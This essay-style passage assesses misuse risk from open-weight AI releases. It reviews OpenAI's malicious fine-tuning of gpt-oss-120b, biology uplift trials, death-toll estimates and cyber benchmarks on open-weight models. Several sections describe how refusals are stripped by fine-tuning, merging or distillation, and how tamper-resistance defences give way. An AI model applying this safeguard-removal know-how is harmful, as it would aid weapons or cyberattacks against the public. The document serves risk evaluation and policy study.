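METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and the published paper from the discussion of these thresholds.

The most important gap in the threat model may be one that METR mentions in a footnote to its review. OpenAI assumes an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget and harmful intentions. METR notes that it was not asked to consider an organisation with more resources that makes the model more dangerous, perhaps by accident, such as a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights.

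This case avoids the sceptics' objection that a group able to repeat OpenAI's fine-tuning would have other routes to harm. The start-up does not want to harm anyone. It wants a model that is good at biology, and it may have years of unpublished experimental results to train on, which OpenAI did not have. Someone with few resources and bad intentions can then download the result. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training for harmless skills such as general science could also produce dangerous capability, but they tested only what their assumed attacker could do. They also mention that altered versions of other models are already public. One of their examples, an "uncensored" DeepSeek-R1, came from the search company Perplexity.

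The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this kind of handover central to its account of attackers. It distinguishes four groups: ordinary users who rely on other people's tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. A release reaches all four at once, and the least capable can use what the most capable produce. Because others can alter a released model, the framework says developers should assess a range of possible derivative models before release, as well as the version they deploy.

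The start-up example matters less if such companies rarely publish their weights, and one that has spent heavily on a specialised model has commercial reasons to keep it private. But one publication would be enough, for the same reason that one leading laboratory's release is enough.

### What OpenAI left untried

Wallace and colleagues are frank that they "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation", and they give three reasons.

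The team's training data was small and patchy. Teaching a model dangerous skills requires material that specialists have carefully prepared, and the team had relatively little. Its cybersecurity data included plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no real cases of previously unknown software flaws. Training on such data may mainly make a model better at solving puzzles.

Their scaffolding was also simple, little more than a browser or a terminal. Earlier research had shown that models do better with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to helper agents. Specialist security software or combining several models might also help. This limitation probably matters most in cybersecurity, where most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. A better scaffold is meant to correct these weaknesses, and more training on puzzles would do little about them.

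The team did no further pre-training either. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge at this stage. OpenAI had filtered dangerous material, especially material on biological hazards, out of gpt-oss-120b's pre-training text. Wallace and colleagues accept that further pre-training on the removed documents might achieve more than reinforcement learning did.

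Wallace and colleagues also have some evidence that attackers may not get quick gains from extra pre-training on biology. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of the released model's pre-training collections, but had not done this for o4-mini, which performs about as well on general benchmarks. If biology text made much difference, o4-mini should have been clearly better at biology, but the two models scored about the same after anti-refusal training.

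That is reassuring about ordinary biology text. Half of a very large collection probably contains most of its important ideas several times over, so a model trained on that half gains little from the other. But Wallace and colleagues didn't test whether a model might gain more from a smaller set of specialised documents whose content was not in its training data in any form.

Their other attempts at elicitation support the sceptics better. In biology, asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help. In cybersecurity, they tried training the model on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. The gains were at most four points. When several methods stop at about the same level, the model may well be near its ceiling. But the team describes its work on scaffolding as brief, and it did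 not try the more elaborate kinds it lists among its limitations.

OpenAI's researchers also left out one of the three dangers that the company's framework tracks, a model's ability to speed up AI research. They thought that gpt-oss-120b was far from "High" capability in this area and that a little fine-tuning would not change this. The released version did no better than OpenAI's earlier models in the model card's tests, which supports the first point, but nobody checked whether fine-tuning would make a difference.

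In the model card, OpenAI says that its capture-the-flag results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability", because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. This seems to conflict with Wallace's description of the exercise as a rough upper bound on harm. Both can be true if the evaluators' advantages over a typical attacker outweigh everything they left out. That was probably the case on the day of release, but it becomes less certain as outsiders' tools improve.

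Research on safeguards also gives reason to distrust tests that stop early. Some developers try to make a model's refusals hard to remove and measure success by how much harmful training the model withstands. Casper and colleagues report that these developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but outside testers have found no defence that holds for more than several hundred training steps. (The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples.) They add that even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

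*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four open-weight models by continuing the same harmful training for three full passes through the data. In all 72 runs with a defence, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. Some defences did much better than others, and one kept harmfulness low on one of the models. In some runs, the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, which makes it less useful to an attacker. A defence that looked strong under a fixed training budget had often only delayed the attack.

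These results concern refusals and do not apply directly to capability. A person who invents a defence hopes that the attack will fail, whereas OpenAI's evaluators were trying to make theirs succeed. Refusals are also much easier to change than knowledge or skill, as the results for gpt-oss-120b show. But the warning about fixed budgets still applies to capability tests, because a result after a set amount of training does not show what more training would do, unless the scores had already levelled off.

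Fine-tuning is also only one way to alter a model. Casper and colleagues list others that can weaken safeguards, including merging a model with another, removing some of its parameters and training a second model on its outputs. They say researchers have hardly studied these as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering. Apart from gpt-oss, they knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release. For most models, then, the public has only results from the released version, which understate capability far more than OpenAI's test did.

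### Whether a low score can justify a release

The AI researcher David Krueger takes the argument furthest. He told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang). A high score proves that the model can perform that well, but a low score may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to find it.

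Krueger is right that no test can prove a model safe, but a low score can still be good evidence. If skilled people try hard to bring out an ability and every method they use fails, the model is less likely to have it. How much less likely depends on the quality of the effort, so the limits on OpenAI's test matter. The evidence may also get weaker as models approach the thresholds. In the same month, according to Zhang, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

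Dario Amodei nevertheless wants tests to decide which models developers may release. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, his July 27, 2026 reply to the industry's open letter, he proposes mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He says that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He also says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he was rejecting accusations that the company wanted to shield its closed models from competition.

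His own worries make this a demanding standard for the tests. He points out that nobody can withdraw released weights, and he fears that capable models could help attackers weaponise a dangerous virus quickly, while defences would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a developer who finds out a year after release that its test missed something could not recall the model, and society could not build defences in time. Testing before release therefore needs a safety margin for what the evaluators miss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends treating an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed model, which would provide such a margin.

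A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's biology results in an online post, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*. He thought OpenAI had done a reasonable job for "low/moderate effort elicitation", but he was not convinced that the results ruled out "High" capability. He put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect count as "High" at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 additional bioterrorism deaths in expectation (an average over possible outcomes). He still tentatively supported the release because he expected it to save more lives in the longer term, and he mentioned its value for safety research, including Redwood's own.

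His figures are personal judgements, and some people who replied to the post thought they overstated the risk. One argued that gpt-oss-120b did much worse on unusual or private tests than on well-known benchmarks, and that it made things up too often to be of much use. The researcher conceded that this was plausible. Another, who had worked in a laboratory, said that existing tests are poor predictors of biological risk because so much of the work depends on manual skills that are hard to write down.

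## Biology: how far a higher score carries into real ability

Researchers can test whether benchmarks miss manual skill by putting novices in a laboratory and measuring how much a model helps them. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did this in the summer of 2025. Its trial is the best evidence so far on how much a higher score adds to what people can do, at least in biology, where many of the bottlenecks are physical. Very few participants finished the work, which makes the result less decisive.

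### What the biology tests cover

OpenAI tested the biology skills of gpt-oss-120b entirely on computers, and other well-known tests work the same way. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts who took parts of it scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialties, as METR (2026) notes in a post by one of the organisers of Active Site's trial.

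Such tests do not measure an attacker's motives or ability to carry out the physical steps that Guerra described, from obtaining materials to releasing the agent.

A novice may also get less help from a model than its benchmark score suggests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the trial, points out that experts write the benchmark questions in experts' vocabulary. A novice may not know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, or think of the right follow-up question.

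This gap also appears in tests that involve no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on written and multiple-choice biology questions. Novices with AI help averaged 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, better than the experts, but the latest models score 55% to 61% on their own, according to Hindustan Times. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The rest suggests that novices leave much of a model's knowledge unused.

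In an earlier exercise, published in 2024, RAND tested for uplift by having teams playing non-state attackers plan a biological attack with or without a language model. AI CERTs, a certification company, gives figures that appear to come from this exercise. In those figures, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and nobody did any laboratory work. The highest score is still interesting, though, because it went to a team that concentrated on getting around the models' safeguards.

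### Active Site's trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

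The trial used the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges. One of them, o3, outscored the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on most of OpenAI's biology tests. The trial therefore gives a rough idea of what novices could do with a model at that level, although nobody had trained these models for harm.

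The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed them, compared with five without it. The table shows this result and several others from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means the AI group did better.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio, with 95% interval where given |
|---|---|---|---|
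| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Core tasks, later statistical model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, later statistical model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The result on the core tasks leaves open whether AI helped. Only nine people finished, and the AI group would have done better than the internet group if two more of its members had finished. The team had recruited enough people to detect the gap it expected, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group finishing. The actual completion rates were far lower, which made the trial much too small. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had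 tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The interval runs from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely to succeed) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. But other results point the same way. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked.

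The trial does make a very large effect unlikely for these models and these users. The earlier example of a four-step attack assumed that a model tripled the chance of passing one step, which is outside the interval for a typical task. The result also surprised a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, who had expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR says several people lowered their estimates of the current risk afterwards.

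An attacker would have a harder time than the trial's participants in some ways and an easier time in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous project. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study between sessions or ask anybody for help, and had four hours of training in using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk, and cite OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss in that warning.

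### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Better models could help novices a great deal if the novices failed because the models misled them, but might not help much if they failed because they were clumsy. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out how much these wrong answers mattered.

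Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set that Active Site provided, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people whose last attempt used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked. Only 12 people succeeded, so fewer of the failures happened at the laboratory bench than the original count suggested.

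Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable design and 17 had a workable one. Counting only people with a workable design raises the success rate at the bench from 12 in 56, or 21%, to 12 in 29, or 41%. If a better model had given all 60 people who requested materials a correct design, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Still, wrong advice seems to have been at least as big an obstacle in this task as lack of manual skill.

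Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded requests. If so, real ability may rise faster than test scores once models become reliable. Suppose that a task takes five separate pieces of correct advice and that novices can't spot errors. A model that is right 80% of the time gets all five right in 33% of cases, and a model that is right 95% of the time does so in 77%. If 41% of the people with correct advice then succeed at the bench, the 15-point gain in accuracy more than doubles overall success, from 13% to 32%. The example assumes that the errors are independent, but it shows why the trial's modest result may not hold for newer models.

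Only another trial could confirm this, and as of early November 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models, or of any model fine-tuned for harm. The closest thing is a claim by the developers of LabOS, which monitors a person's work through augmented-reality glasses and corrects mistakes as they happen. They say complete beginners using it produced data within a week that looked like the work of a researcher with ten years' experience, according to OhmyNews' *천재의 시대는 끝나고 AI 장비의 시대가 온다* (2026), a Korean citizen-journalism article. LabOS began as a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model from Alibaba. The article describes no control group, so this is weak evidence, but live coaching could plausibly help more than a chat window. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because it showed them what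 to do.

METR proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark. METR accepts that the proposal does not work for irreversible releases. A developer who publishes weights has to rely on existing trials, which will usually have tested older models.

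### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biosecurity specialists have long taken comfort in tacit knowledge, or know-how that is hard to put into words. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1960s that researchers depend on learned practices and traditions as well as written methods. By this reasoning, someone with perfect instructions for making a weapon would still fail without experience. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. Researchers have to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time, and they don't learn that from textbooks alone.

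Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey challenged this view in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they argue that what people call tacit knowledge is a collection of separate capabilities, many of which a model may be able to explain. Know-how that somebody has put into words is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey claim that models from late 2024 could already give meaningful help, and that developers underestimated the risk in their safety assessments partly because they treated tacit knowledge as a barrier.

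Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb without any scientific training. He learned from online material and worked through unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey say his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work from written sources, but not how many can, because people who try and give up rarely leave a record. It also gives the sceptics some support, because Breivik managed without a language model. If most people with his persistence could do the same, a model would add little to their chances.

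In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) take a more moderate position than their title suggests. They sort laboratory skills by how long each takes to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor or weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in order, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions, or diagnosing an undocumented failure, can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object to treating all these skills as equally hard, and they say that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic ones.

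They support this by citing the number of people who have those skills, including the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, an annual competition in engineering biology. But most of those students have teachers and a working laboratory, which makes the example less convincing. Active Site's trial is a better test of what people can learn alone, and it partly supports each side. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of participants managed it with only the internet. Hardly anyone completed all three core tasks, though.

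At the expert end of the list, even the newest models are unreliable. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. These were based on what the scientists had decided, so a good alternative would lose marks if the laboratory hadn't chosen it. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed that they had the relevant knowledge. That should worry evaluators, because further training or better scaffolding might also fix a weakness that a hint can fix.

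Most of the dispute therefore depends on whether a serious attack needs skills that take years to acquire. If basic skills are enough, lack of experience will delay an attacker by months at most, and a model that gives correct advice could remove much of the remaining difficulty. If an attacker has to solve problems that nobody has written about, the barrier is much stronger. Public evidence is unlikely to settle this, since anyone who could demonstrate the answer in detail would have good reason not to publish it.

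### Agents and biological design tools

An attacker could also use a language model to operate other software, such as biological design tools, which predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones. Using these tools normally takes specialist knowledge, so most amateurs have been unable to use them. In a June 2026 RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues examined whether AI agents could reduce the need for that knowledge.

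The team gave seven leading models web access and asked them 61 questions about which tool to use, each in a multiple-choice and an open version. Many scored around 80% when the question described what the tool should do. All of them did worse on a separate set of questions that described a realistic goal and left them to work out what kind of tool they needed. In a second set of tests, agents had to run two tools on simplified tasks. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes when working unsupervised. Giving the agents more biological detail did not reliably improve their results.

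Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can handle many of the first steps in using these tools. They did not make any of the designs in a laboratory or check whether they would work. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* similarly reports that agents could use protein design tools, but not consistently.

These findings expose a gap in OpenAI's test, which gave the biology version of gpt-oss-120b a web browser but no specialist design tools. The scores therefore leave out whatever such tools might add. In RAND's study, the leading closed models often refused the riskier tasks or were stopped by a filter, but an attacker could remove the refusals from an open-weight model and run it without a filter. Somebody would still have to turn a design into a physical product, and would face the same difficulties as Active Site's novices.

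### The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

Estimating how many deaths released models could cause requires guessing at numbers that no trial has measured. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year in expectation, and stresses that the figure is very uncertain. This estimate covers all models above that level of capability, whereas the estimate of 2,000 deaths mentioned earlier was for the release of gpt-oss-120b, which probably fell below it.

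Nearly all of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the author says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, or some of the pandemics would have to be much deadlier than COVID-19. He mentions that far deadlier events are possible and that one attack could inspire others, but does not say how much each contributes to his estimate.

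The estimate is easier to examine in parts. Let $b$ be the yearly chance that amateurs cause a pandemic of this size without such models, and let $u$ be the factor by which the models multiply that chance. The expected number of additional deaths a year is then

$$30{,}000{,}000 \times b \times (u - 1)$$

The table shows the result for three invented values of $b$ and three values of $u$.

| Yearly chance without the models | Models multiply it by 1.4 | by 2 | by 5 |
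|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,200 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 12,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 1% | 120,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |

Active Site's trial bears only on $u$, and only indirectly, because its estimate of 1.42 was for a typical laboratory task and an attack includes many steps outside the laboratory. The forecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. On their view, most of a large gain in the laboratory would not carry over to the likelihood of an outbreak. With $b$ at 0.1%, a doubling gives 30,000 deaths a year, and a fivefold increase gives 120,000.

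The value of $b$ matters just as much, and nobody has measured it. It depends largely on how many reasonably competent people try to cause a pandemic, as the post acknowledges, and that number could change. The post raises the concern that a well-publicised attack could lead to imitation, as with mass shootings. When RAND (2026) announced its biosecurity strategy, Guerra said that AI is lowering motivational barriers as well as technical ones. In the formula, a model that doubled the number of attempts would double the risk even if it gave no technical help.

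The author thinks that much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability, and that filtering virology out of a model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. One reader of the post compared the estimate with deaths from epidemics and pandemics since 1900, which average about 2.4 million a year when scaled to today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of about 4%.

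The estimate also depends on its baseline, a world in which nobody has released open-weight models like these and closed models have good safeguards. Even against that baseline, the author thinks releasing them would probably do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to study how to prevent AI systems from escaping human control. The baseline is becoming harder to apply to any particular release. Guerra told RAND in October 2026 that the open-weight models her team tested were comparable to the leading closed ones. Once one model that can greatly help amateurs is publicly available, releasing another adds only a small part of the estimated 100,000 deaths.

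## Cybersecurity: how far a higher score carries into real attacks

A language model can carry out much of a cyber attack itself by entering commands, reading the results and trying again. In biology, a novice would have to carry out its advice in the lab. Test scores should therefore be a better guide to real attacks in cybersecurity than in biology, but they are still imperfect, mainly because evaluators nearly always test models on targets that nobody is defending.

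### From puzzles to defended networks

The capture-the-flag puzzles in OpenAI's test are the furthest from a real attack. Every puzzle has a solution, whereas an attacker examining a real program may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. The puzzles also leave out choosing a victim and moving from one machine to the next. However, the security writer Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most of these challenges, because criminals want easy money. He adds that flaws known for years still work well for opportunistic attackers, and that he has seen no rise in the use of previously unknown ones.

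A poor puzzle score is therefore not very reassuring about ordinary crime. It is more informative about the attackers who worried OpenAI most, advanced groups that use AI to scale up their operations. Wallace and colleagues expect these groups to cause most of the catastrophic harm in cybersecurity.

Other tests use real software flaws. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model has to turn each flaw into an exploit, or working attack, and gets credit for partial progress. At the highest level, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the target.

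This test leaves out the work of finding the flaw. It may also reward memory, since a model can have read about a public flaw during training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws may also be harder, which could explain some or all of the gap. But the security firm Irregular found that memory also played a part in a flaw-finding test of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

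Simulated networks come closer to a complete attack. The best known is The Last Ones, which AISI uses to test whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work. The network has a planted attack route and no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts.

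AISI has since built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to the attack. AISI had also turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

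AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable claim about capability, because better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. But the results don't set a minimum for harm, because a good security team might have stopped the same attack in its first hour.

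Evaluators can't freely attack live companies to find out how well a higher test score predicts success in real attacks. Real incidents show that AI agents can get into defended systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. But we can't calculate a success rate from these incidents, because nobody counts the attacks that failed.

### The cost of being noticed

An attacker who fails can often try again. Wallace and colleagues arrived at their figure of 367 attempts per challenge by fitting a curve to gpt-oss-120b's scores on the professional puzzles and extending it to 75%. Their formula for the share of challenges solved after $k$ attempts is

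$$1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a single attempt and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that resemble one another. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, each retry adds less, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The number of attempts needed depends heavily on $\alpha$. If $p$ is 5%, independent attempts would reach 75% after about 27 tries, but with $\alpha$ at 0.56 it would take about 360. A scaffold that made the model try something different each time could therefore reduce the number sharply. The estimate is rough, and Wallace and colleagues describe their method as naive.

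Whether 367 attempts are too many depends on where the attacker makes them. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can fail 366 times without anyone knowing. The cost need not deter them either. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. At those prices, 367 runs would cost about $17,000 and $440 respectively.

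On a live system, every failed attempt may alert the defenders. If they have a 1% chance of noticing each attempt, the chance of making 367 attempts unnoticed is $0.99^{367}$, or about 2.5%. If they have a 0.1% chance, it is about 69%. Wallace and colleagues are right that needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who has to stay hidden, at least where the defenders are watching.

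The deterrent has gaps, though. Much of the software that companies use is available to anyone, so an attacker can practice on a private copy until an attack works, then use only that attack on the victim. The attacker has to work out live only what is particular to the victim, such as the layout of its network. A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can also spread the attempts over hundreds of companies, and loses little if one of them notices.

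The number of attempts needed also falls as models become more reliable. A 75% chance of at least one success takes about 13 independent runs if a model succeeds in one run out of ten, and two if it succeeds in seven out of ten.

Staying hidden seems to be the skill that has improved least. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on short tests of attacking networks and of finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This supports the sceptics where defences are good, but many organisations lack good defences. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

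### How far open-weight models have come

The models in those last examples are closed. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, when neither that model nor o3 could complete even an easy simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, an open-weight model completed The Last Ones.

That model was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. They first published the results on July 23, 2026, four days before the weights were due to be released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in this field until then, and with the leading American closed models. The exact ExploitBench score for the American models and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

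| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | none reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of the browser flaws but never completed an attack. For somebody who wants to take over a computer, its score of 32% may therefore be worth little more than zero. The result on the simulated network is more worrying. The two institutes conclude from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Because there were only ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but even an unreliable tool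 is useful to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

Kimi K3 exploited none of the browser flaws it was tested on, but a later model did better. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing its weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then compared it with its own closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had stood out in April for building complete exploits without help. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. At GLM-5.3's 12% success rate, Kimi K3 would have had a less than 1% chance of failing all 41 of its tasks, so the improvement is probably real, although different organisations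 ran the two tests.

Other evidence fits Anthropic's conclusion, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in open weights being seen as dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, so the closed models were still well ahead.

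Several organisations have tried to measure that lead in months by finding a closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates.

| Source of the estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, short tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated networks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
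| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

CAISI's July figure is based on its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates that model, released in June, as similar in cyber capability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The last row is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. AISI gives an overall range of four to seven months. It treats its result on simulated networks as weaker evidence than its result on short tasks because there are fewer networks than tasks.

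In July, AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 matched that jump on browser flaws in about four months. Haigh estimates that open-weight models lag by four to six months, and expects some with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

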